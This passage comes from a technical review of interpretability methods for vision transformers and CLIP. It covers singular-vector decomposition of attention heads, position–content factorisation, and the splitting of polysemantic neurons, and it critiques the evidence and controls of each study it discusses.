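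Maiorca also describes an experiment from the follow-up study *Head Pursuit* that tested whether the study's method works with an incomplete list of words. The researchers collected toxic words from Mistral-7B's answers, used some of them to find relevant heads, and reversed those heads' contributions. A separate classifier then labeled fewer of the model's answers as toxic. Reversing the same number of random heads from the same layers left toxicity unchanged or increased it. ResiDual would benefit from a similar control, but the *Head Pursuit* interventions act on whole heads, so they cannot show whether a head's components represent separate concepts.

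Splitting a model into smaller parts does not guarantee that each part has one meaning. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) splits the output of CLIP models that end a convolutional network with an attention layer into contributions from pairs of one neuron and one attention head. One pair had "butterfly" as its strongest description, with smaller weights for "roses" and "grizzlies". Many pairs had fewer meanings than whole neurons, but some of the images that activated them most strongly still showed unrelated things.

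*From Weights to Concepts* (2026) also divides CLIP's heads into directions, but it finds them by applying SVD to each head's weights, so they do not depend on the dataset.

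## Singular vectors of an attention head's weights

ResiDual computes a head's principal components from its outputs, so they depend on the images used. In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues decompose the head's weights instead, which requires no images. Their method, SITH (Semantic Inspection of Transformer Heads), applies SVD to the matrix that determines what a head passes on, then describes the resulting directions with text. Most of their tests cover the 64 heads in the last four layers of OpenCLIP's ViT-L, the same heads to which Gandelsman and colleagues applied TextSpan.

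### The directions a head reads and writes

SITH analyses only a head's value-output matrix. Gentile and colleagues write tokens as rows, so their matrix *W* is the transpose of $W_{VO}$ in the earlier formulas. SVD factors it as

$$W = U \Sigma V^\top = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

A token *z* then contributes

$$W^\top z = \sum_i \sigma_i \,(u_i \cdot z)\, v_i$$

multiplied by its attention weight. The head measures how far the token points along the left singular vector $u_i$, scales the result by the singular value $\sigma_i$, and writes it to the residual stream along the right singular vector $v_i$. In ViT-L, each head has 64 such pairs.

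In some heads, the strongest pairs share a theme. The five strongest pairs in head 8 of layer 23 all concern colours, with output directions for red, purple, blue, orange, and a mixture of yellow and blue. Gentile and colleagues found similar colour heads in ViT-B-32 and ViT-H-14.

The labels for the reading directions are harder to interpret. In the same colour head, the pair that writes purple has a reading direction labelled orange, and the pair that writes blue has one labelled yellow, although one would expect the head to write the colour it reads. These labels may be unreliable, because Gentile and colleagues label both the reading and writing directions using the projection that CLIP applies to its final output, and they suspect that it fits the reading directions less well.

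### Agreement with principal components

For one image, let $m = \sum_j \alpha_j z_j$ be the average of the tokens, weighted by attention. Apart from a constant bias, the head's contribution is $W^\top m$. If *C* is the covariance matrix of *m* across images, the covariance of the contributions is

$$W^\top C\, W = V \Sigma\, U^\top C\, U\, \Sigma V^\top$$

PCA returns the eigenvectors of this matrix. If *C* is the identity, so is $U^\top C\, U$, and the expression reduces to $V \Sigma^2 V^\top$. The right singular vectors are then the principal components, and the variance along $v_i$ is $\sigma_i^2$. So SVD of the weights gives the same directions as PCA would if the inputs varied equally in every direction.

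Real inputs do not vary this way. Some concepts are much more common in photographs than others, and concepts such as snow and skis tend to appear together. Attention also selects among the patches, so a head that attends to faces has a different *C* from one in the same layer that attends to backgrounds.

Unequal input variances alone can change only the order of the directions. If the inputs along $u_1$ and $u_2$ are uncorrelated, with variances of 1 and 9, and the singular values are 2 and 1, the output variances are 4 and 9, so PCA ranks the second direction first. Correlations rotate the directions. If both input variances are 1, the correlation is 0.5 and the singular values are still 2 and 1, the first principal component lies 17 degrees from $v_1$. With singular values of 1.1 and 1, the angle is 40 degrees.

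The two methods also rank directions by different properties. A singular value measures how strongly the head would respond to an input, while the variance of a principal component measures how much the head's output varied on a particular set of images. A pair can have a large singular value even if its reading direction rarely occurs in photographs.

Neither method has to find the concepts. Suppose a head reads snow and wheels along perpendicular directions $r_1$ and $r_2$ but writes them along $f_1$ and $f_2$, which are 60 degrees apart. Then $W = r_1 f_1^\top + r_2 f_2^\top$, and

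$$W^\top W = f_1 f_1^\top + f_2 f_2^\top$$

This is the matrix that PCA decomposed in the earlier example with two overlapping concepts. The singular values are 1.22 and 0.71, and the writing vectors point along $f_1 + f_2$ and $f_1 - f_2$. Both vectors mix $f_1$ and $f_2$, even though the calculation used no images. Decomposing the weights removes the dependence on a dataset, but the directions must still be orthogonal.

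### COMP: naming a vector with several concepts

A single phrase may describe a singular vector poorly. For example, if a vector represents red apples and the pool of phrases contains only "red" and "apple", the nearest phrase captures only half the meaning. Gentile and colleagues therefore approximate each vector as a sum of a few concepts with non-negative weights, using an algorithm called Coherent Orthogonal Matching Pursuit (COMP).

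To name a singular vector, SITH first maps it into CLIP's shared space. Image and text vectors occupy separate regions of that space, so SITH subtracts an average image vector from the singular vector and an average text vector from each concept. The average image vector comes from Conceptual 12M, a large set of captioned images. SITH finds its directions without images, but it uses this dataset average to name them.

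COMP starts with the whole vector as the remainder *r*. In each round, it gives every unused concept $\gamma$ the score

$$\mathrm{score}(\gamma) = \langle r, \gamma \rangle + \frac{\lambda}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \langle \gamma, s \rangle$$

where *S* is the set of concepts chosen so far. The first term rewards a concept for explaining the remainder. The second is the coherence term, the average similarity to the concepts already chosen, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$. In the first round, when *S* is empty, only the first term applies. COMP adds the best concept to the set, recalculates all the weights without allowing negative values, and updates the remainder. With $\lambda = 0$, this is an existing method called non-negative orthogonal matching pursuit (NNOMP).

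The pool consists of about 1.35 million entries from ConceptNet, a multilingual database of general knowledge. The table shows some results for $\lambda = 0.3$ and up to five concepts per vector.

| Writing vector in ViT-L | Concepts chosen by COMP |
|---|---|
| First of head 8, layer 23 | Pink red, red telephone, red and white factors, scarlet reds, red background |
| First of head 7, layer 22 | Late December, winterwear, barren trees in winter, winter buds, winter in valley |
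| First of head 4, layer 20 | Two girls, doublepack, two combatants, comedy duos, two credit cards |
| Second of head 3, layer 22 | Shirt arm, nest table, tablebases, tabletopped, table |
| Fourth of head 0, layer 23 | Comforting drink, paramount titles, steel wines, stainless iron |

The third list is coherent because its entries all involve two of something, though they name different things. The last two lists mix concepts, and Gentile and colleagues summarise them as "shirt, table" and "steel + drink". As with principal components, the sign of each pair of singular vectors is arbitrary. COMP allows only positive weights, so its list describes one end of a direction, although the head can write in either direction along it.

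### Fidelity and interpretability scores

Gentile and colleagues measured fidelity as the cosine similarity between a singular vector and its reconstruction from the chosen concepts. To measure interpretability, they had the language model GPT-5-mini rate the coherence of each list of concepts from 1 to 5. They compared COMP with NNOMP and with simply taking the most similar concepts.

Selecting the most similar concepts produced coherent lists but reconstructed the vectors poorly, and adding more concepts helped little. NNOMP reconstructed the vectors well, but its lists were less coherent. COMP best balanced coherence and reconstruction in all four layers, and both of its scores rose towards the last layer.

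*From Weights to Concepts* plots these scores without printing their values. The axis for average fidelity over the four layers ends at about 0.6, so the average is no higher than that even with 50 concepts per vector. A cosine similarity of 0.6 means that the reconstruction accounts for only 36% of the vector's squared length. Some of the loss comes from the test itself, which projects each vector from ViT-L's 1,024-dimensional residual stream into the 768-dimensional shared space and so discards part of it before COMP decomposes it. Gentile and colleagues suggest that some vectors also encode information that no concept can describe.

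They then replaced the singular vectors of the last layer with their reconstructions, and zero-shot accuracy on four datasets fell only negligibly. The reconstructions therefore preserve what these tasks require from that layer. However, they left the other 23 layers unchanged, and a reconstruction can preserve accuracy even if its concepts describe the vector's meaning poorly.

### Coherent labels as evidence of a single meaning

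The prompt for GPT-5-mini uses the term "monosemanticity score" for its rating, but the model receives only the list of concepts and their weights, without the vector or any images. COMP and NNOMP describe the same singular vectors, so a difference between their ratings can only come from how they choose the concepts.

The coherence term can make COMP miss a second meaning. Suppose a vector is 0.98 times "red" plus 0.2 times "bus", and the two encodings are perpendicular. NNOMP and COMP both pick "red" first, which leaves a remainder of 0.2 times "bus". Suppose the pool also contains "scarlet", which has a similarity of 0.8 to "red" and none to "bus". NNOMP gives "bus" a score of 0.2 and "scarlet" a score of 0, so it picks "bus". With $\lambda = 0.3$, COMP adds 0.24 to the score of "scarlet", so it picks "scarlet" even though that explains none of the remainder. If the weight of "bus" were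 0.6, COMP would still pick "bus".

When COMP recalculates the weights in this example, "scarlet" gets a weight of zero. Several published lists contain entries with very small weights, such as "southern california" at 0.02 in a list that begins with "ocean beach" at 0.13. These entries may appear mainly because they resemble the others, although overlap between concepts can also produce small weights.

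A coherent COMP list is therefore weak evidence that a vector is monosemantic. A mixed list is more informative, since COMP selected unrelated concepts despite its bonus for similar ones. The supplement to *From Weights to Concepts* describes NNOMP's explanations as "polysemantic", but NNOMP's lists are not conclusive either, because in a pool of over a million entries, some phrase will match the remainder of any vector by chance. One could lower $\lambda$ to zero in steps and record which vectors keep the same theme, which would be better evidence that they are monosemantic because the theme would not depend on the coherence term.

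Gentile and colleagues checked the labels against images. For each singular vector, they retrieved the four images from Conceptual 12M whose class tokens at that layer were most similar to it. GPT-5-mini then rated how well the images fitted the concepts, from 0 to 2. SITH scored well in all four layers, especially the last, and better than TextSpan with either pool.

This test checks more than whether the lists are coherent, but it is lenient. The judge is instructed to be imaginative and to accept symbolic and metaphorical links. Two matching images out of four are enough for the top score, so a vector that responds to red objects and to something unrelated could pass. The class token also contains the output of every earlier component, so an image may match a vector because of what other heads wrote.

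### Suppressing and amplifying concepts

Setting $\sigma_i$ to zero removes one pair of singular vectors and leaves the rest of the head unchanged. Gentile and colleagues tested this on the Waterbirds dataset, where the background often leads the model to the wrong class. GPT-5-mini rated the lists for all 4,096 singular vectors in the last four layers by how clearly they described an outdoor background or location. The researchers then removed every vector rated 3 or higher out of 5.

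| Change to the model | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Equal number of random singular values set to zero | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| TextSpan's location heads set to zero | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| Background singular vectors removed | 82.7% | 70.6% |

The labels clearly identify vectors that carry background information, but the advantage over removing whole heads is less certain. Gandelsman and colleagues had done slightly better on the worst group by using averages instead of zeros for the location heads. SITH can also remove vectors from heads that TextSpan did not remove, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of working within a head. A stricter control would have drawn the random vectors from the same heads as the labelled ones.

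The effect on unsafe images and text was much smaller. Gentile and colleagues removed vectors that GPT-5-mini rated as strongly related to categories such as violence and nudity, and set the singular value of moderately related ones to −1, which reverses their contribution. They measured how often the correct safe item appeared in the top ten results. This rate rose from 29.3% to 29.5% for unsafe text queries and from 38.9% to 40.4% for unsafe image queries. Safe-CLIP, a model trained for this purpose, reached 46.3% and 62.3%, but did worse than the edited model on safe queries.

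To amplify useful concepts, they multiplied each singular value by a factor of at least 0.8 that grew with the similarity between its singular vector's concepts and those associated with the class names. Accuracy rose from 76.5% to 77.5% on a flower dataset, from 50.1% to 50.9% on textures, and from 36.6% to 36.9% on aircraft. Random factors lowered accuracy slightly on all three. The gains are far smaller than those of ResiDual, which learns its weights from labelled images. Neither method's gains show that each vector represents one concept.

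### Changes during fine-tuning

Gentile and colleagues also used SITH to examine fine-tuning, in which a trained model learns a new task. They trained the value and output weights of the last four layers on flowers, pets and birds, using both full fine-tuning and LoRA, which restricts the weight change to a low-rank matrix. Each head's writing vectors barely changed, as measured by the same weighted similarity that Basile and colleagues used to compare datasets.

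They next applied SVD to the difference between the new and old weights, $\Delta W$, and used COMP to name its singular vectors. GPT-5-mini judged most of them relevant to the new task. The names included "alpine flowers" for the flower dataset, "english bulldog" for pets and "black catbird" for birds.

Their abstract concludes that fine-tuning primarily reweights a stable set of directions instead of learning new features. The stable vectors are consistent with this, but the similarity score gives most influence to large singular values, so a small new direction would hardly lower it. If fine-tuning only changed the singular values from $\Sigma$ to $\Sigma'$, the difference would be

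$$\Delta W = U(\Sigma' - \Sigma)V^\top$$

and its singular vectors would be those the head already had. Comparing the vectors of $\Delta W$ with the original ones would test this directly. Names that fit the task do not, since a new flower direction would also have a suitable name.

### Separating position from content

The value-output matrix does not describe which tokens a head attends to. Attention can depend on both what a patch shows and where it is, so a head can mix position and content as well as unrelated concepts. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) introduces BFD, which separates position from content and then applies SVD to the query-key weights. The paper compares a supervised ViT-B with the base version of DINOv2, using 5,000 ImageNet images.

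BFD's first stage splits the activation of the token at position *p* in image *x* into three parts:

$$f^{(p)}(x) = \mu_1 + \mu_p + \mu_c(x)$$

The layer average $\mu_1$ is the mean over all images and positions. The position part $\mu_p$ is the mean over images at position *p*, minus $\mu_1$. The content part $\mu_c(x)$ is the remainder, so its mean over images is zero at each position.

Under this definition, the position part includes what photographs usually show at each place, as well as the model's record of the place itself. Suppose a sky feature has strength 1 in 80% of images at a patch near the top and in 10% at a patch near the bottom, and is otherwise absent. Its averages at the two positions are 0.8 and 0.1. When both patches show sky, subtracting these averages leaves the content part with a strength of 0.2 at the top and 0.9 at the bottom.

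To check the separation, the researchers trained linear classifiers to identify a patch's position. With the full activations, accuracy was almost perfect in the early layers and fell to about 20% in the deepest, with DINOv2 ahead in the middle layers. Accuracy was no better than chance when the classifiers used only the content part.

The chance result follows from the definition if the classifier and the averages use the same images, as they appear to here. Every position then has the same average content vector. At zero weights, the gradient of the classifier's loss depends only on differences between these averages, so it is zero. Because the loss is convex, no other linear classifier can do better. Position could still affect other properties of the content part, such as its variance, that a non-linear classifier would detect.

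### Decomposing the query-key interaction

BFD's second stage applies SVD to the product of the query and key weights, $W_Q W_K^\top = U \Sigma V^\top$. These matrices differ from those in SITH. Before normalisation, and up to a constant factor, the attention that a query token *a* pays to a key token *b* is

$$\sum_i \sigma_i \,(a \cdot u_i)(b \cdot v_i)$$

Each term, called a mode, is large when the query token points along $u_i$ and the key token along $v_i$. Splitting both tokens into layer average, position and content turns each mode into nine products, such as the one between the query's content and the key's position. The researchers average the two orderings of each mixed pair, which leaves six types of interaction, and use the squared size of each product as its energy.

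There is some reason to expect these modes to match the features that a head compares. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) trained a toy model with 20 features in 10 dimensions. Its attention head was trained to respond when one feature appeared in the query and another in the key. After training, the first pair of singular vectors aligned with those two features. In a larger run with 100 features in 50 dimensions, the head compared 20 pairs of features, and all of them aligned with singular vectors. The features relevant to the head had become closer to orthogonal to the others, which allowed the orthogonal singular vectors to match them.

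Franco and colleagues also proved that the alignment is exact if the features are spread evenly in all directions and the head compares only one pair. It is approximate if the features overlap only a little. They note that features in real models may be spread unevenly, in which case some singular vectors may point along directions shared by many features. When their toy head had to compare more features than it had dimensions, some features shared a singular vector.

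In the language model Pythia-160M, Franco and colleagues typically needed only one to four modes to account for the attention of the heads they examined. Randomly rotating the singular vectors removed this sparsity, so it depends on these particular axes. The largest contributions often came from modes with small singular values, so a head's top few vectors may describe it poorly. They did not test vision transformers. A random rotation would also be a useful control for SITH, because its random baselines change which vectors the edits affect but keep the same axes.

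### How heads and modes divide content and position

Content-content and content-position interactions made up most of the attention energy in both vision models, particularly in deeper layers. DINOv2 had more energy in content-position interactions than the supervised model in every layer. Its content interactions were also spread over many modes, while those of the supervised model were concentrated in a few.

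Images from DINOv2 illustrate the types of mode. Some content-content modes link parts of an object, such as an eye and a head. Position-position modes follow patterns such as a sweep from left to right, whatever the image shows. Content-position modes respond to an object part differently depending on its position.

The researchers measured specialisation by placing all 9,216 modes of each model in a triangle whose corners represent the layer average, position and content. Most modes lay near a corner, slightly more so in DINOv2, so the researchers conclude that individual modes have specialised roles.

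The way they normalise the energies may exaggerate this. For each head and each type of interaction, they divide a mode's energy by the total over all modes, and the appendix appears to use these shares for the triangles. Suppose a head has a total content-content energy of 100 and a total position-position energy of 1. A mode with 10% of the first and 50% of the second has energies of 10 and 0.5, so 95% of its energy comes from content. If we compared the shares instead, 0.1 and 0.5, the mode would look 83% positional. A mode near the position corner may therefore be important for the head's positional interactions even though most of its energy comes from content.

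The evidence on whole heads is less clear. The main text of *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* divides heads into content-content, content-position and position-position types. The appendix locates the specialisation in individual modes "rather than at the level of whole heads", with different modes in one head supporting different interactions. Both accounts can be true if a head has one dominant type but also contains modes of the others. The published maps of heads and modes cannot show how common this is, because they give every head the same total for each type of interaction.

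A mode that is specialised in this sense is also not necessarily monosemantic. For example, a mode that links eyes to heads in some images and wheels to cars in others would count as pure content, although it handles two unrelated concepts. BFD can separate a positional signal from a semantic one, but it does not divide the semantic part into concepts.

The researchers also applied PCA to the position parts of all the patches. In DINOv2, the patches stayed arranged in a flat grid through every layer, while in the supervised model they collapsed almost to a line by layer 5. The content parts changed more between early and late layers in DINOv2. The researchers propose that keeping the grid while developing the content explains why DINOv2 is better at recognising whole shapes. They did not test this by altering the position signal and measuring shape recognition. The two models also differ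 in patch size, and DINOv2 uses extra register tokens, so the comparison does not show that self-supervised training alone caused the difference.

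## Splitting neurons that respond to several concepts

Unlike an attention head, a neuron outputs a single number for each token or position, so it has no internal axes to rotate. If a neuron responds equally to apples and sports fields, its output alone doesn't show which of them is in the image. Splitting the neuron requires more information, which can come from the other neurons in its layer, the earlier neurons that activated it, or what later layers do with its output.

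### Grouping images by the activations of the whole layer

O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, use the other neurons in the layer. They take the 100 images that activate a neuron most and record the activations of the entire layer for each one, averaged over positions. A hierarchical clustering method merges similar images until the remaining groups are further apart than a chosen threshold, which sets the number of groups. K-means clustering then assigns the images to that many groups, and the researchers discard outliers and any group with fewer than five images. The concept vector of a group *G* is its average activation vector $\bar{x}_G$, scaled to length one:

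$$v_G = \frac{\bar{x}_G}{\|\bar{x}_G\|}$$

They tested this on a late 2,048-neuron layer of Inception V3, a convolutional network. Neuron 35 responded to apples, sports scenes and three images with a net-like pattern. The method dropped the net-like group and produced one vector for apples and one for sports. Its filtering kept only 52 of the 100 images that excite the neuron most, so the two vectors leave out the other 48.

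The number of concepts the method finds in a neuron depends on the threshold. Neuron 1 responds to underwater scenes, which the method split into scuba divers and general views such as coral. At a higher threshold, the two groups merged into one. A count of two therefore doesn't establish that a neuron responds to several distinct concepts.

To test whether the vectors represent recognisable concepts, O'Mahony and colleagues showed eight participants images with large projections along one vector, plus an intruder image from another. The participants always found the intruder, and they agreed with the proposed labels 97% of the time. The vectors came from the first eight neurons in the layer, so they were not hand-picked, but the sample is small.

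The researchers also report that images in a group are much closer to their concept vector than to the neuron's axis. This is weak evidence, because the concept vector is the group's scaled mean, and no direction has a larger average dot product with the group. The mean also includes whatever else the images share, so the apple vector may partly represent leaves or bowls. The concept vectors do not add up to the neuron's axis. The neuron is a starting point for finding directions in the layer, and another neuron that responds to apples might lead to much the same vector.

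### Grouping images by what drove the neuron

Two images can activate a neuron for the same reason but differ in everything else. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, in *PURE* (2024), therefore group images by how much each neuron in the previous layer contributed to the activation. For neuron *k*, the contribution of an earlier neuron *i* is

$$R_i = A_i \,\frac{\partial A_k}{\partial A_i}$$

where $A_i$ and $A_k$ are the activations of the two neurons. The derivative measures how strongly *k* would respond to a small change in *i*, so an earlier neuron scores high only if it is active and *k* uses it.

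Suppose neuron *k* adds up the activations of a neuron for fur and one for maze-like lines, and gives zero weight to a third for sky. The activations of these three neurons are (2, 0, 3) for a dog outdoors, (2, 0, 0) for a dog indoors, and (0, 2, 3) for a maze outdoors, so neuron *k* has an activation of 2 for all three. The outdoor dog's activations are closer to the outdoor maze's (a distance of 2.8) than to the indoor dog's (3). The contributions to neuron *k* are (2, 0, 0) for both dogs and (0, 2, 0) for the maze, so the sky doesn't affect the distances between them.

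PURE computes these contributions for a neuron's top 100 images and uses k-means to divide the images into two groups. Each group becomes a "virtual neuron", and a new image goes to the group whose centre is closest to its contributions. In the second-to-last layer of ResNets trained on ImageNet, this separated hairy dogs from mazes, and lipstick from boars. To measure how distinct the groups were, Dreyer and colleagues cropped each image to the part that mattered to the neuron and compared the crops using CLIP. PURE's groups were more distinct than groups based on activations, and almost as distinct as groups made by clustering DINOv2 representations of the crops. The same trends held with three, four or five groups.

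These tests do not establish how many concepts a neuron responds to, since k-means splits even a monosemantic neuron into as many groups as requested. The method also assigns an image that contains both a dog and a maze to only one of the two virtual neurons. Finally, it assumes that different concepts activate the neuron through different earlier neurons. *VisionLogic* describes a ResNet feature that responds to both fox ears and church tops, possibly because both are triangular. If the same earlier neurons detect the triangle in both cases, PURE would have little basis for separating them, although one could also call that feature monosemantic.

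Both methods could in principle be applied to vision transformers, but neither study tested one.

### Following a neuron through later attention heads

*Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) calculates what a neuron contributes to the output through later attention heads, which it calls the neuron's second-order effect. The direct effects of CLIP's MLP neurons are nearly constant, so they reveal little. Ablating a neuron is also uninformative, because other neurons carry the same information and compensate for the loss.

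A neuron *n* with activation $p_i(I)$ on token *i* of image *I* adds $p_i(I)\, w_n$ to that token, where $w_n$ is a fixed vector from the MLP's output weights. Each later head moves part of this to the class token. Adding up these parts over all later heads *h* gives

$$\phi_n(I) = \sum_{h} c_h(I)\, g_h, \qquad c_h(I) = \sum_i \alpha_i^{h}(I)\, p_i(I), \qquad g_h = P\, W_{VO}^{h}\, w_n$$

The number $c_h(I)$ is the average of the neuron's activations, weighted by the head's attention. The vector $g_h$ is the direction in which the head writes the neuron's signal into CLIP's shared space, and it is the same for every image. The full calculation also handles layer normalisation the same way as for direct effects.

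The experiments mainly used OpenAI's ViT-B-32, which has 12 layers. The neurons with the largest second-order effects were in layers 8 to 10, which are just before or among the layers whose heads have the largest direct effects. Replacing the second-order effects of all neurons in layer 9 with their averages lowered ImageNet accuracy to 29.6%, while replacing the same neurons' activations with their averages lowered it only to 52.3%. Gandelsman and colleagues attribute the difference to self-repair, in which later layers compensate for a missing component. The drop to 29.6% therefore reflects how much information the second-order effects carry, but it is larger than the drop that losing the neurons would cause.

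Averaging out any one neuron's effect had little impact on accuracy except in the fewer than 2% of images where the effect was largest. The neuron could still respond to several concepts, because 2% of the images in a balanced set of 1,000 classes is as many as 20 entire classes contain.

### One direction for several concepts

With many later heads, a neuron's second-order effect could vary in many directions. It stays close to a single direction if the coefficients $c_h(I)$ rise and fall together. Suppose that $c_h(I) = s(I)\, k_h$, where $s(I)$ depends on the image and $k_h$ is fixed for each head. Then

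$$\phi_n(I) = s(I) \sum_h k_h\, g_h$$

and only the length changes from image to image. This is plausible because the same activations $p_i(I)$ appear in every coefficient. A neuron that is inactive everywhere passes nothing through any head.

To test this, Gandelsman and colleagues computed the first principal component $r_n$ of each neuron's largest effects. They replaced every effect with a multiple of $r_n$ plus a constant, and accuracy hardly changed. In layer 9, the first component explained only 48.2% of the variance, compared with 11.0% for the effects measured by ablation, so classification apparently depends little on the remaining variance.

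A neuron with one output direction can still respond to several concepts. If it fires for both yachts and convertibles and writes the same vector $r_n$ each time, $r_n$ can resemble both concepts, but later computation that uses only this vector can't distinguish between them.

Because $r_n$ lies in the shared space, Gandelsman and colleagues could describe it with orthogonal matching pursuit, using either common English words or sentences that GPT-3.5 wrote for the ImageNet classes. The table shows the first four entries for three neurons in layer 9. A minus sign marks a negative weight.

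| Neuron | Sentences (shortened) | Words |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Falling snowflakes; a person in extreme weather; −a bucket on a construction site; a holiday service | Snowy, frost, closings, advent |
| 2137 | A lime garnish; candies in glass containers; −lifeboat equipment; a melting popsicle | Refreshments, gelatin, sour, cosmopolitan |
| 2914 | A stretch limousine; a pinstriped suit; a celebrity caricature; a Bullmastiff's neck folds | Motorhome, yacht, cirrus, cabriolet |

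Using two pools helps show which entries depend on the wording. Both lists for neuron 4 concern winter, and even "closings" and "advent" fit. For neuron 2914, vehicles appear in both lists, but the suit and the dog appear in only one. The images with the largest effects for this neuron show both cars and boats, which is more direct evidence that it is polysemous than the phrases are.

With 128 entries per neuron, the reconstructed directions nearly matched the model's original accuracy, whether the entries were words or full sentences. As with TextSpan's longer lists, that many entries in a 512-dimensional space could reconstruct a direction well without describing its meaning. The short lists are easier to interpret but preserve less accuracy.

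### Adversarial images as a test

If neurons link unrelated concepts, adding one concept to a picture should sometimes make the model detect the other. Gandelsman and colleagues tested this with pairs of classes such as dog and deer. They selected the 100 neurons whose directions aligned best with the difference between the two class vectors, then used the text decompositions to find words linked to the wrong class through these neurons. A language model wrote scene descriptions that included the correct class and these words, and an image generator turned them into pictures. The researchers removed synonyms of the wrong class from the words and deleted pictures that showed the wrong class or lacked the correct one.

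The table gives the average number of pictures out of 100 that CLIP misclassified. The last column gives the results for words chosen without using neurons, by picking those whose encodings are closest to the difference between the class vectors.

| True class → wrong class | Second-order effects | Random neurons | Effects measured by ablation | Similar words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse → automobile | 5.3 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
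| Dog → deer | 22.7 | 0.3 | 6.3 | 3.3 |
| Bird → frog | 8.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Ship → truck | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ship → automobile | 7.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 1.3 |

The neuron descriptions clearly identify words that influence the model, especially for dog and deer. For bird and frog, the advantage over similar words is no larger than the variation between runs. Most pictures failed to fool CLIP, and a successful one does not prove that a polysemous neuron was responsible. For example, a forest could make a dog look more like a deer to CLIP simply because deer live in forests.

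The analysis follows what attention heads pass on, but it also leaves out how neurons change attention weights, paths through later MLPs, and interactions between neurons. In a ViT-L-14 trained on LAION, the second-order effects were also sparse and close to one direction, but their impact was smaller and spread over more layers.

### Pairs of one neuron and one head

The second-order effect adds up the signals from all later heads. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) keeps them separate, but in ResNet-based CLIP models, where attention pooling, a single final attention layer, combines all positions into one output. For neuron *n* and head *h*, the contribution is

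$$r^{n,h}(I) = \Big(\sum_i \alpha_i^h(I)\, z_{i,n}(I)\Big)\, W^{n,h}$$

where $z_{i,n}(I)$ is the neuron's activation at position *i* (plus a positional term) and $W^{n,h}$ is a fixed row of the head's value-output matrix. The sum in brackets is a single number, so a pair can only ever write along one line. The researchers present this as an experimental finding, but it follows from the formula. The informative result is that whole neurons do not behave this way.

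| Contribution rebuilt from | ImageNet accuracy, RN50x16 | ImageNet accuracy, RN50x64 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 70.7% | 73.9% |
| One direction per pair | 70.7% | 73.9% |
| One direction per neuron | 66.9% | 71.0% |
| Two directions per neuron | 69.0% | 72.8% |
| Three directions per neuron | 69.7% | 73.3% |

A small share of the pairs carries most of the information. Keeping a fixed 20% of them and averaging out the rest lowered accuracy by about 5 points. Keeping the top 10% of pairs preserved nearly 38 points more accuracy than keeping the top 10% of neurons. However, each neuron belongs to 48 pairs in the smaller model, so 10% of the pairs contains far more components than 10% of the neurons.

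A pair can be more selective than its neuron because the head's attention determines where the neuron's activation counts. Neuron 624 responds to butterflies, and its pair with head 21 responds most to butterflies on clothing. The text method missed this distinction, and the pair's direction was much more similar to "butterfly" than to "butterfly clothing". The researchers found other examples by examining six neurons, using ChatGPT to suggest which pairs to inspect. They chose the six from thirty neurons whose directions matched some word well, so the examples may not be typical.

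Many pairs remain polysemous, since a head may attend to both of the unrelated objects that excite a neuron. The researchers measured how spread out each unit's top ten images were in the embedding space and found far more tightly grouped pairs than tightly grouped neurons. But they compared raw counts, and because pairs outnumber neurons, there would be more tightly grouped pairs even if the proportion were the same.

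The same algebra applies to vision transformers. In the second-order formula, each head contributes $c_h(I)\, g_h$, which is also a number times a fixed vector, apart from normalisation constants, so a neuron and a later head also form a pair with one output direction. The evidence on sparsity and narrower concepts may not carry over, however. In the ResNet models, attention pooling is the final step, so the pairs account for the whole output, while in a vision transformer a neuron's signal can also pass through later MLPs. Whole neurons also behave differently in the two architectures, since one direction per neuron was nearly sufficient in CLIP's vision transformer.

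### Reading the signs of coordinates

Nalagatla, in *Bag of Dims* (2026), argues that reading concepts from a transformer requires no such decomposition. The paper proposes that each coordinate of a layer's output encodes content in its sign and confidence in its size. One could then read a concept by checking the signs of a set of coordinates, without training a sparse autoencoder.

The test gives each coordinate a score for each category. If the coordinate is positive in a share $p_+$ of the category's images and a share $p_-$ of all others, the score is

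$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1 + |p_+ - p_-|}{2}$$

which is 0.5 for an uninformative coordinate and 1 for a perfect one. Nalagatla applied it to the final class token of DINOv2-Base and a supervised ViT-Base, using 1,000 ImageNet images and 12 broad categories, or superclasses. At least one of the 768 coordinates scored above 0.70 for 9 superclasses in DINOv2 and 11 in ViT-Base.

The best coordinate for birds in DINOv2 had a modest score of 0.701, which could mean that it is positive for 70% of birds and 30% of other images. In this sample, that would be about 27 of the 38 birds and 289 other images.

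Choosing the best of 768 coordinates also makes it easier for small categories to succeed by chance. Suppose a coordinate is positive in half of all images, regardless of what they show. With 11 flower images, it scores above 0.70 if it has the same sign in at least 10 of them. The probability of this is 24/2,048, or about 1.2%, so on average 9 of 768 such coordinates would pass. The table compares expected numbers like this one with the published counts.

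| Superclass | Images | Expected by chance | DINOv2 | ViT-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flower | 11 | 9.0 | 9 | 29 |
| Furniture | 12 | 4.9 | 2 | 6 |
| Cat | 13 | 2.6 | 26 | 48 |
| Primate | 18 | 0.1 | 30 | 107 |
| Dog | 118 | Below 0.1 | 0 | 8 |

The results for cats and primates are well above chance, but DINOv2's results for flowers and furniture are not. Nalagatla reports that all 12 superclasses outperformed random sets of images in layer 11 of both models, but the counts of 9 and 11 come from the final layer and use the fixed threshold of 0.70.

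Even a high score would not show that a coordinate is monosemantic, because the test checks only whether a category has an informative coordinate, not whether that coordinate also responds to other things. Suppose snow and wheels each appear independently in 10% of images, and a coordinate is positive exactly when at least one of them is present. For snow, $p_+$ is 1 and $p_-$ is 0.1, so the score is 0.95. The score for wheels is also 0.95, even though the coordinate is fully polysemous.

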